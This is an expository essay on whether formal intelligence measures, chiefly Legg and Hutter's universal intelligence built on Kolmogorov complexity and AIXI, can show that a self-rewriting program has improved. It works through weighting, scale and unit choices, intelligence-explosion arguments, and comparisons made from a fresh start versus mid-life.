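# Formal intelligence measures as yardsticks for whether a program has improved itself

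## What does it take to say that a program has improved itself?

A self-improving program rewrites its own code or writes its own replacement, and the new version performs better. Comparing the files is enough to confirm that the code has changed, but confirming that the program performs better requires a measure, a rule that ranks the old version against the new one. Formal intelligence measures are mathematical definitions meant to provide such a rule for programs of every kind. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best known of these measures, which scores a program on its performance across every environment that a computer could simulate.

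A program that changes its own code has not necessarily improved. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves to evade detection software but still do exactly what they did before. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls this self-modification and reserves the word "self-improvement" for changes that raise performance. The distinction is easy to apply to a program with a single job. A sorting program that returns the same sorted lists in half the time has improved. With general-purpose software, Yampolskiy points out, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it difficult to defend the claim that the new version is an improvement.

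### Tasks and weights

Suppose a program solves 80 percent of a set of arithmetic problems and 40 percent of a set of chess puzzles. It rewrites itself, and the new version solves 70 percent of the arithmetic problems and 60 percent of the chess puzzles. If the two sets have equal weight, the average rises from 60 to 65 percent. If arithmetic counts three times as much as chess, the average falls from 70 to 67.5 percent. The new version has a higher average only if arithmetic gets less than two thirds of the total weight.

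Neither verdict is a mistake. Ranking the versions requires stating which tasks count and how much. The new version ranks higher under every weighting only if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Legg and Hutter describe the same problem in human intelligence testing, where different cultures value different abilities, and they call the problem of weighting performance in different areas fundamental.

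The scale should also stay the same between measurements. An IQ score compares a person with a larger group, usually people of the same age. Legg and Hutter think this would work badly for machines and want an absolute measure instead, because the population of machines keeps changing as technology advances. A program could drop in the rankings even if its code hadn't changed.

### Getting better at improving

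In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Besides a rising score, Good's argument requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next machine. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis in *The Singularity* (2010). He defends a version of Good's argument but allows that the thesis could fail. A more intelligent system might not be a better designer, or returns might diminish, with a 10 percent gain leading to a 5 percent gain in the next generation and 2.5 percent in the one after. If the gains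 kept halving forever, they would raise intelligence by only about 21 percent in total.

Yampolskiy gives a more everyday example, in which a program that makes other programs run faster is applied to its own code. It might gain 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second, and nothing after a few more. The early passes are real self-improvement, but they aren't recursive self-improvement, in which the system "gets better at getting better". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that predictions of rapid, self-driven growth in machine intelligence rest on growth assumptions without enough support.

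Two versions of a program may solve the same arithmetic problems and chess puzzles even though one writes much better successors. Their scores on a test will differ only if writing successors is among the tasks. Chalmers drops the single notion of intelligence and works with separate capacities. Programming ability might amplify itself from one generation to the next, while the capacity people care about is something else, such as a particular kind of reasoning. Whether that reasoning improves along with programming is a substantive question, and the answer may vary with the type of system.

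### Units

An ordering of scores is enough to say that a new version of a program is better than an old one. Claims such as "twice as good" and "improving ever faster" also depend on the spacing of the scores. Four successive versions that score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 look like the start of an intelligence explosion, but on a logarithmic scale they score 1, 2, 3 and 4, which looks like steady improvement. Chalmers concedes that if Good's argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure on which it fails. He therefore admits only measures that agree well enough with intuitive ones, which is sensible but still relies a good deal on intuition.

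In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) works out how a capability measure A could grow when AI systems help to build their successors. In one of his cases, A increases at a rate of A log A, so it becomes a double exponential of time and eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential. The logarithm of A, however, grows only exponentially, and the logarithm of that grows linearly. The shape of the growth curve for the same machines therefore depends on which of these three measures is plotted.

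Some recent models avoid the problem by letting A stand for computational efficiency, the amount of AI labour that a given quantity of computing power yields. Efficiency has a natural unit, but Ord notes that such a model describes an efficiency explosion and does not model the growth of intelligence itself.

Anyone judging whether a program has improved itself also has to decide whether extra speed counts. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether the inhabitants of a simulated world could feel an explosion if everything in that world, themselves included, sped up uniformly. He distinguishes growth in computing resources from growth in intelligence, and Chalmers likewise stipulates that extra speed with no other relevant change adds no intelligence. Someone who pays for computing time may well prefer a yardstick that counts speed. Hutter also separates "numerical intelligence",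 a score such as an IQ, from the "real" intelligence that people would recognise intuitively. A formal measure gives a score, but its defenders still have to argue that the score matches that intuition.

### Agents, environments and value

Legg and Hutter describe a range of tasks without listing them by using a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. In this framework, an environment and an agent take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent is a rule, called a policy and written π, that maps everything seen so far to the next action, possibly with some randomness. The environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history so far. The framework places no conditions on how the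 agent works inside.

Legg and Hutter's example is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess 1, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 80 percent of the time, two heads come up in 64 percent of rounds and exactly one head in 32 percent, so always guessing 1 wins half as often as always guessing 2. A policy that counts heads and adjusts its guess will, after some rounds, do well with either pair of coins. Legg and Hutter mean roughly this when they describe intelligence as an ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments".

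An agent's value in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there, so which of two versions of a program counts as better can depend on how long the test runs. Suppose one version quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while the other spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first version leads by 90 to 36. The second catches up at cycle 640 and stays ahead from then on.

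The usual fix is discounting, which shrinks each reward by a constant factor for every cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95 the agent in effect plans about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter reject this for their purpose, partly because it adds a number that someone has to choose, and partly because for every planning horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. They admit only environments whose rewards can never sum to more than 1. An environment might pay 1/2 for a correct action in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Each environment then carries its own preference between early and late reward, and value needs no further adjustment:

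V(π, μ) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …), which lies between 0 and 1.

Here r₁ is the reward in the first cycle, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on.

### Shortest programs

Legg and Hutter's range of tasks includes every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, so they need a definition of simplicity.

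The definition starts from the Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules for what to write, where to move and which internal state to enter next. An ordinary Turing machine does the one job its rules specify, but a universal Turing machine can take a description of any other Turing machine, together with an input, and reproduce what that machine would do with that input. Programming languages such as Python and LISP have the same power.

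Choose one universal machine U and call it the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x and halt:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it with a loop. The shortest program for a long random string is about as long as the string itself. Charles Alexandre Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves by counting that most strings are like this. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Since each program outputs at most one string, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than 10 bits.

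No program can calculate K for every string. If one could, a search program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds some large number B. The search program would consist of a fixed amount of code plus B itself, which takes only about 2 log B bits. For large enough B, the search program would be shorter than B bits, yet it would print a string that is supposed to have no program that short. One can still approximate K from above by running more and more programs for longer and longer and keeping the shortest found so far that prints the string, but without ever being sure that a shorter one will not turn up.

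### The invariance theorem

The definition of K depends on the reference machine, and a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Take two universal machines, U and W. Because W is universal, some fixed program q makes W imitate U. Put q in front of any program written for U, and W will produce the same output. So the complexity of a string on W exceeds its complexity on U by at most the length of q. The same reasoning runs in the other direction, and together the two bounds give

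|K_U(x) − K_W(x)| ≤ c for every string x,

where c depends on the two machines and not on x. Bédard adds a technical condition, that each machine must accept another machine's programs unchanged behind a label of fixed length. A universal machine that demands its inputs in a wastefully long code falls outside the theorem. For ordinary languages the upshot is that the shortest Python program and the shortest LISP program for the same string never differ in length by more than some fixed number of bits.

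The theorem sets no limit on how large that number can be. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2008) quotes a 1965 remark by Andrei Kolmogorov, who expected "reasonable" machines to agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, close enough to give a text like *War and Peace* a practically unique complexity. He also doubted that anyone could single out one machine without some explicit arbitrariness. Unreasonable machines are easy to construct. A universal machine that prints *War and Peace* when it receives an empty program gives the novel a complexity of zero, and other machines can make its complexity as large as one likes. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff accept this because mathematical models seldom exclude every pathological case. That is reasonable for long texts, but if an object's shortest program is only 20 or 30 bits long, a constant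 of several hundred bits is larger than the complexity being measured.

### Occam's razor as a weighting

Intelligence tests often ask for the next number in a series such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People who answer 10 are applying Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter, who use this example, want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for applying the principle correctly. They therefore give simpler environments more weight. An environment's weight is 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program, so each additional bit halves the weight. An environment with a K of 10 gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a K of 20 gets about a millionth. To keep the sum of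 the weights from exceeding 1, they use a form of K in which no valid program is the beginning of another.

An environment can be complex in this sense and still be easy. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent that does nothing would score perfectly in it, but the environment has a low weight because its complexity is high. They weight by complexity because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how an environment works, and an agent needs such hypotheses before it can know which details matter for reward.

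The halving rule also weakens the guarantee that the invariance theorem provides. A constant added to K becomes a factor in the weight, so if an environment's complexity differs by 100 bits between two reference machines, its weight differs by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰.

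## How does universal intelligence score an agent?

Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, multiplies an agent's value in each environment by the weight of that environment and adds up the products. Its symbol is the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with one term for every environment μ in a set E.

The formula follows their informal definition, an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, almost phrase by phrase. The set E is the wide range of environments, V(π, μ) is the ability to achieve goals, and the goal is whatever the environment rewards. Only the weight has no counterpart in the informal definition, which does not mention simplicity.

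### The parts of the formula

E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Legg and Hutter considered admitting every possible rule for assigning probabilities, but most of these uncountably many rules have no finite description, so nobody could run an agent in them. Most would also have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. Environments with computable probabilities can still be random. For example, a very short program can assign heads a probability of 1/2, even though no program can print a typical infinite sequence of coin flips.

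The cap on total reward looks odd if the environment is the agent's whole universe, since a universe doesn't keep track of reward. Legg and Hutter answer that reward is an interpretation of what happens. Strictly speaking, it should come from a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent, and the cap would then apply to that system. They include the goal system in the environment for convenience, and keep it out of the agent because an agent that controlled its own rewards could simply give itself the maximum.

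The survey *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) proves that the weights add up to at most 1. If the reference machine reads its program from coin flips, the chance that the flips spell out a particular program of n bits is 2^(−n). No valid program is the beginning of another, so the flips can spell out at most one of them, and the chances for all valid programs add up to at most 1. Every value lies between 0 and 1, so Υ does too.

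Υ also has a concrete reading. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, write the same sum as the agent's value in a single environment, the universal mixture, which averages all the others using the weights 2^(−K). Suppose someone draws an environment at random with those probabilities and puts the agent into it without revealing which one it is. The total reward to expect is Υ. (If the weights add up to less than 1, the draw sometimes comes up empty and pays nothing.)

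Other weights would give other measures. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a whole family of them, one for each way of assigning nonnegative weights to environments, and treats Υ as the prototype. An average over arithmetic problems and chess puzzles belongs to the same family, with all the weight on two kinds of task. When a program rewrites itself, the weights stay where they are and only the values change:

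Υ(new) − Υ(old) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × [V(new, μ) − V(old, μ)].

The rewrite counts as an improvement if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses.

### Complexity and difficulty

Legg and Hutter call an environment difficult if the simplest good policy for it is complex. They base each environment's weight on the complexity of the environment itself, not on its difficulty, so that an agent does better on average by using Occam's razor correctly.

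One of their examples is a game with twenty $10 notes. A questioner points to each note in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note, and a player who answers "No" loses it. By the 13th note, any sensible player has settled on "Yes". But the questioner shoots anyone who answers "Yes" to the 13th note, so a player who hasn't spotted the pattern might survive. A measure based on outcomes can't give the sensible player a better score in this game. But the same game without the shooting has a shorter description and so gets more weight, and the sensible player scores higher over the two games combined.

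In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) objects to using Occam's razor to give shorter programs more weight. The razor favours short programs as answers, but in this measure the programs are questions, and longer programs arguably deserve more weight because they are harder questions. Hibbard also recognises that this can't hold for every environment, since infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, so the weights must shrink towards zero as complexity grows. Short programs are more likely to come up in random coin flips, which is a reason to give them more weight if the weights represent how likely an agent is to meet each environment.

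The objection has some merit if the goal is to find out whether a new version is better at hard tasks. But weighting by difficulty would require a measure of difficulty, and the length of the simplest good policy looks no easier to compute than K.

### From random play to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check the formula on a series of agents whose ranking seems clear in advance. An agent that picks every action at random scores near the bottom. It still collects reward in environments that give reward for any action, and an agent that tried to do badly could score lower.

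Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low because its value is high in chess but low in nearly every other environment. If the shortest program for chess, including an opponent, took 1,000 bits, flawless play would add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to Υ.

Legg and Hutter's "basic" agent records the average reward that followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the highest average 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Almost every environment has some regularity that these averages can capture, so basic should score above both the random agent and Deep Blue. The "2back" agent keeps statistics on the last two actions, observations and rewards, so it can find patterns that basic misses.

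"2forward" also plans, by estimating the next two rewards and usually picking the action with the best total. This helps in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in cycle k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down in the next cycle gives 2^(−k−1). Climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the reward of resting for both cycles, but an agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom unless it climbs by chance.

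The environment that separates 2back from basic has two actions, up and down, and nothing to observe. It gives a reward whenever the agent's latest action differs from the one before. In Legg and Hutter's version, the rewards start at 1/8 and halve every cycle, for a total of at most 1/4. The figures here use rewards four times as large (1/2, then 1/4, and so on), so the maximum total is 1. Random play switches actions half the time and earns 0.5 on average. Steady alternation earns 1, or 0.95 on average if the agent acts at random in a tenth of the cycles, as 2back does. If the shortest program for this environment had 10 bits, its weight would be 1/1,024, and going from random play to steady alternation would add about 0.5/1,024, or 0.0005, to Υ.

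That is the gain from one environment. Another environment, about equally simple, rewards repeating the previous action, so an agent that always alternates earns nothing there. Across both environments, that agent does no better than chance. An agent that learns can do better. For example, it might alternate at first and switch to repeating if the first reward doesn't arrive. The table assumes that both environments have a K of 10.

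| Agent | Reward for alternating | Reward for repeating | Contribution to Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00098 |
| Always alternates | 1 | 0 | 0.00098 |
| Alternates, changes rule if the first payment fails | 1 | 0.5 | 0.00146 |
| Acts at random for five payments, then follows the right rule | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.00101 |

The slow learner in the last row finds the right rule in both environments but gains almost nothing, because only 1/32 of the reward is left by then. Hibbard raises the related problem that lucky actions at early steps in simple environments may count for more than good choices in very difficult ones. Legg and Hutter accept that the score depends on how quickly an agent learns from data. E also contains environments that give reward late, where a slow learner loses less, but an instruction such as "give no reward before cycle 1,000" lengthens an environment's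 program and so reduces its weight.

The same arithmetic casts some doubt on Legg and Hutter's ranking of the agents. They argue that 2back scores higher than basic because it can adapt to every regularity that basic can. But 2back's larger table takes longer to fill, so it could fall behind where rewards come early. Their ranking is plausible, but they have not proved it, and they concede that for more complex agents it is usually hard to establish which of two scores higher. So nobody can assume that a rewrite raises Υ merely because it adds memory or plans further ahead.

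No agent can score higher than AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI starts by giving every environment the weight 2^(−K). As observations and rewards come in, it shifts weight towards the environments that made them likely. Before each action it considers every possible course of future interaction and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. This makes it the best possible agent for the universal mixture, and Υ is an agent's value in that mixture. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the necessary condition that AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine.

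Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence. Better evidence comes from theorems about AIXI that don't involve Υ, such as the result that its performance converges to the optimum in any environment where a general agent can achieve this. AIXI is not the best agent in every environment, however. Hibbard describes an environment that uses a table of everything AIXI might do in its first n steps to give AIXI no reward during those steps, while giving some other agent full reward.

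### A definition without a procedure

No program can compute Υ in general, because the weights depend on K. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls this uncomputability the major downside of an otherwise attractive definition, and develops a practical test that samples environments.

Legg and Hutter defend the definition by comparing it with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so people run a set of statistical tests. If randomness were defined as passing those tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that still counted as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should define the concept in its strongest form and keep looking for better tests.

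This is a good argument in the case of self-improvement, because a program that knew the battery could rewrite itself to pass it, much like the constructed sequence. But someone comparing two versions of a program also needs to know which is better, and the definition may not provide an answer. Suppose a rewrite gains half the reward in one environment, loses half in another and changes nothing else. The shortest known program for the environment with the gain is 40 bits long, and the shortest known program for the one with the loss is 43. The rewrite looks like an improvement. If someone then found a 38-bit program for the environment with the loss, the rewrite would count as a deterioration.

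A rewrite that does at least as well in every environment and better in some is safe from such reversals. Mathematicians may be able to prove that a rewrite meets this condition for small, fully specified agents, but proving it for a large program would be a remarkable achievement.

### The ceiling

Since AIXI has the highest possible score, universal intelligence has a maximum. Hutter writes that "at face value" this would rule out the intelligence explosion Good predicted.

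Hutter starts with a world that consists only of games of tic-tac-toe. Programs can easily learn a perfect strategy, and nothing can play more intelligently than that, however fast computers become. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but the search is far too large to carry out. Programs can get closer to perfect chess without reaching it. Hutter expects the same of Υ, because AIXI is uncomputable and real programs can only approach its score.

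The ceiling limits the total gain from an unbroken run of improvements to less than 1, so such a run contains fewer than 1,000 rewrites that each add 0.001. On this scale, a program can keep improving forever, as in Good's chain of ever better machines, but its gains must eventually shrink towards zero.

Hutter doesn't think this settles the matter, because among agents that are all close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in Υ might decide which of them survives or gains power. He compares this to sports in which the winner takes everything after winning by a split second, but admits that the analogy is weak. The weakness matters because the definition of Υ doesn't connect a difference in score to its consequences. An advantage of 0.0001 could come from one simple guessing game or from a small edge in a vast number of complex environments.

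The other possibility is to change the scale. Suppose the best chess program has intelligence I = t at time t, on a scale where perfect play is 1. Its score rises steadily to 1 and stops. If we instead measure intelligence as 1/(1 − I), the same program scores 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and its score approaches infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity, probably without a real explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at t + 0.001 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at t.

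The maximum of Υ is below 1 because E includes environments that never give any agent a reward, so 1/(1 − Υ) is bounded too. Using 1/(Υmax − Υ) instead, where Υmax is AIXI's score, gives a measure that grows without limit, but the value of Υmax is unknown.

Much also depends on where humans are on the scale. If they score very low, machines could rise so far above them that people would experience an explosion, even if the scale has a ceiling. If humans are already near the top, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people, but not incomprehensibly so. Hutter doubts that humans are near the top but cannot rule it out. Legg and Hutter also wonder whether a person would score all that high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

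### Units of improvement

On Hutter's original scale, a gain of 0.001 in Υ means 0.001 more expected reward in a randomly drawn environment. The rescaled measure is based on the remaining distance to AIXI, and a program's score doubles each time it halves that distance. People often talk about error rates in this way, as when they say that going from 98 to 99 percent accuracy halves the errors. Neither scale is wrong, and both rank any two versions of a program in the same order.

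The unit of reward in Υ is fairly arbitrary. Alexander (2019) points out in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that every environment has counterparts that are identical except that they multiply all rewards by 10,000 or by 0.00001. Υ's cap on total reward rules out many of the inflated copies, but the deflated ones remain in E. Alexander therefore has each environment vote for whichever of two agents earned more there, and each vote counts the same however small or large the difference in reward.

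With infinitely many voters, the method needs a rule for which sets of environments count as winning blocs. Alexander uses an ultrafilter, a collection of sets that serves as the list of winning blocs. For any set of environments, either that set or everything outside it is a winning bloc, and the overlap of two winning blocs is also a winning bloc. An ultrafilter guarantees that any two agents can be compared, and that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. To keep a single environment from dictating the result, the ultrafilter must also be "free". Free ultrafilters exist, but the proofs are non-constructive and nobody can write one down.

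Alexander's method determines whether a new version is better, but not by how much. If a list of environments contains no repeats, a finite set of them is never a winning bloc under a free ultrafilter, so an agent's results in the first million environments don't affect the comparison. In Υ, by contrast, a finite set of environments determines nearly all of an agent's score.

### Do simple environments decide the score?

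Hibbard observes that, for any reference machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part ε of an agent's score. This is because the weights are positive and add up to at most 1, so a finite number of them accounts for all but ε of their total. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) makes the related criticism that the simplest problems get very high weight. A measure that mostly recorded performance in a few toy environments would be a poor yardstick for a program that was getting better at hard ones.

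The number of environments grows with complexity almost as fast as the weight of each one shrinks, so the halving rule supports the criticism less than it seems to. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves that the number of objects with complexity close to n bits is 2^(n−K(n)), within a constant factor, where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. The exponent is less than n because a valid program has to indicate where it ends, which takes about K(n) bits.

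The theorem is about objects such as strings, but it also applies to environments. For every string, one can define an environment that works like a combination lock, giving reward only if the agent's first actions spell out that string. This environment is about as complex as the string, so each level of complexity has at least roughly as many environments as strings. It cannot have many more, because each environment needs its own program and the number of valid programs follows the same formula.

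Multiplying the number of environments near n bits by the weight of each gives

2^(n−K(n)) × 2^(−n) = 2^(−K(n)).

Describing the number n takes few bits. K(n) is at most about log n + 2 log log n, with logarithms to base 2, so the combined weight of the environments near n bits is at least some constant divided by n(log n)². Between n = 10 and n = 1,000, the weight of a single environment falls by a factor of 2^990, or about 10^298, while the bound on the combined weight falls by a factor of only 900.

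The total weight of environments beyond n bits also shrinks slowly. Summing the same bound shows that this weight is at least a constant divided by log n. If it shrank at exactly this rate, halving it would mean squaring the cutoff, from 100 bits to 10,000. Hibbard's finite number of environments may therefore be immense. There are about 10^26 environments near 100 bits alone, up to a constant factor that depends on the reference machine. The constants matter for simple environments, however, and a specially built machine can put half the total weight on one environment.

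So simple environments need not dominate the sum, although simple patterns may still have a large influence on it. Adding a string of irrelevant symbols to the alternation environment makes it more complex, but an agent that ignores the symbols can earn just as much. A lemma in the *Lecture notes* implies that all such copies together have about as much weight as the original, again within a constant factor. An agent that learns to alternate and to ignore the symbols therefore earns reward in the copies too. Some of the weight at high complexity still goes to simple skills, and some goes to combination locks, which an agent can open only by luck.

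A skill that helps in only one complex environment adds almost nothing to Υ. If chess has a K of 1,000 bits, a rewrite that turns a hopeless player into a perfect one adds at most 10^(−301), unless what the program learned also helps in many other environments. If the same rewrite makes the program lose a millionth of the reward in one environment with a K of 10, Υ falls by about 10^(−9), and the perfect chess player scores lower than the version it replaced.

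## What is compared when a program rewrites itself?

Universal intelligence gives each policy a score, and even a program that rewrites itself has only one policy. Suppose it runs its original code for 100 cycles, then writes a replacement that chooses every action from cycle 101 on. The original code and the history determine the replacement, so they also determine its actions. The original and the replacement therefore make up one policy with one value of Υ. Rewriting can't raise that value because it already includes the benefit of every rewrite the program will ever make.

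The same is true of ordinary learning. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation. The estimates change with experience, and so do the program's choices, but the rule for updating the estimates and using them to choose actions stays the same. In the paper's framework, the program follows a single policy throughout.

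Matt Mahoney (2008) asked a mailing list, in *Is there a model for RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), for a simulated world in which agents improve themselves without an outside fitness test or outside information. Three months later Mahoney posted a draft definition. A member who signed as Denis (2008) replied in the thread *A model of RSI* that self-rewriting is "only an illusion", because nothing substantial separates a program from its data. Denis's example was a recursive program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of stacked discs. The program keeps a changing list of pending steps in memory. Someone who took that list for the program would see a program rewriting itself, although the real code never changes. Mahoney conceded that the draft did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple program with a goal.

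To judge whether a program has improved itself, we have to divide its history into versions and treat each version as a separate policy. The old version has to run with rewriting turned off, or its score will include results produced by the new version.

### Fresh start or mid-life

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) write universal intelligence in a form that gives a policy a value after any history. This value is the policy's expected reward from then on, with the weights of the environments updated to fit the history. Υ is the value after the empty history. Two versions of a program can therefore be compared from a fresh start, using their values with no history, or in mid-life, using their values after the history so far.

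The two can disagree. Take two environments with equal weight, each with a left and a right button. Only the left button gives rewards in one, and only the right button in the other. The rewards available in successive cycles are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The old version of a program presses left first, then stays with left if it got a reward and switches to right if it didn't. From the second cycle on, it picks a button at random in a tenth of the cycles, so it collects 95 percent of the later rewards on average.

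Suppose the first press fails. Then the right button must be the one that pays, and payments worth 0.5 remain. The program could now rewrite itself in at least two ways. One replacement always presses right. Another uses the old method without the random presses, but the rewrite deletes its record of the first press, so it tries left again.

| Version | Fresh start, left pays | Fresh start, right pays | Fresh-start average | Mid-life, reward still to come |
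|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.975 | 0.475 | 0.725 | 0.475 |
| Always presses right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No random presses, record deleted | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

From a fresh start, the replacement with the deleted record is the best of the three and the one that always presses right is the worst, but in mid-life this ranking is reversed.

The mid-life comparison favours "always right" because that version has a fact about this environment built into it. It can no longer find out which button gives the reward, but the comparison does not count this loss because the program no longer needs that ability here. Mid-life values also change when nobody has edited the code. The old version can expect 72.5 percent of the available reward at the start and 95 percent of the remaining reward after one failed press, a large gain that comes entirely from one observation.

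The mid-life comparison is still valid. If the program will spend the rest of its existence with these two buttons, its owner should prefer "always right". But "more capable" usually means something closer to the fresh-start average.

Testing a version from a fresh start requires deciding what it takes along. Suppose the old version keeps its memory and therefore presses right first in the next environment. It now earns 0.475 if left pays and 0.975 if right pays, so its average is still 0.725, and knowing about one environment has gained it nothing overall. But if a memory file contained a good general method of planning, deleting it before the test would hide a real gain. Since Denis has a point about programs and data, it seems arbitrary to count the method only if the program stores it as code.

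### Same outputs, less time

Υ has no term for computing time. If a rewrite halves the time the program needs for each decision but changes none of the decisions, the policy is the same and so is its score, whether it is measured from a fresh start or in mid-life. Yampolskiy distinguishes modest speed-ups from a move to a fundamentally faster class of algorithm, but Υ measures neither. Orseau and Ring point to AIXI as the extreme case. It has the highest score but, if built, would compute forever without taking an action.

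Other internal differences don't affect Υ either. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table, and argued that it would not be intelligent however well it talked. Legg and Hutter take a purely functional view, in which only what an agent does matters. If a program computes its actions and a table lists the action that program would take after each history, the two have the same Υ.

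Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs with identical behaviour is the more intelligent one, and finds it hard to separate speed from intelligence. Speeding up the agent and its environment equally changes nothing, but speeding up only the environment gives the agent more information per action and less time to process it. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation but has fewer observations. Either change may lead to better decisions, probably up to some limit.

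Extra speed can affect Υ when the program uses it to choose different actions. Anytime algorithms return better answers the longer they run. A chess program of this kind that becomes twice as fast can search further in the same time and may then play different moves. If it plays the same moves in half the time, its score does not change.

Legg and Hutter's environments wait for the agent's next action, however long it takes. Computer scientist Stuart Russell's theory of bounded optimality drops this assumption. As Orseau and Ring describe it, the program runs for a fixed slice of time in each cycle, perhaps 0.01 seconds, and if it has no action ready, a default action is used.

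Suppose that the right button gives a reward, the default is to press nothing, and a program always chooses the right button but needs three slices to decide. It presses the button every third slice and collects 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + …, which is 1/7, or about 0.14. A rewrite that decides within one slice collects 1. A further rewrite that needs only half a slice still collects 1.

Orseau and Ring combine Russell's idea with universal intelligence by limiting the computation steps per cycle and the total memory for code and data. The score then depends on both the program and the machine it runs on. On hardware three times as fast, the slow version would already have collected 1, so the first speed-up would not have raised the score.

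### When a rewrite counts as an improvement

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program with a built-in definition of improvement. In *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (2005), the machine starts with ordinary problem-solving code, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function. The utility function assigns a number to how well things go, typically the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life, given its present state and that of the environment.

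The searcher generates candidate replacements and tries to prove that switching to one of them now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. As soon as it has a proof, the machine switches. The replacement may differ from the current code in every part, including the searcher.

This is a mid-life comparison because the machine never restarts. With suitable axioms, a Gödel machine could prove that "always right" is an improvement. But its comparison differs from the one in the table because the old version can still change. If the machine keeps its current code, it continues searching and may find a better replacement later, so a rewrite must also be better than waiting.

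The utility also accounts for the time and resources that computing uses. In the two-button example, switching to "always right" in mid-life gains 0.025. If installing it used up a cycle, the program would miss the reward of 1/4 and collect only 0.25, compared with 0.475 for the old version. Waiting wouldn't help, because the next reward is always half of what remains. A speed-up that leaves every output unchanged can count as an improvement under this utility if the saved time brings in reward or the axioms penalize computation.

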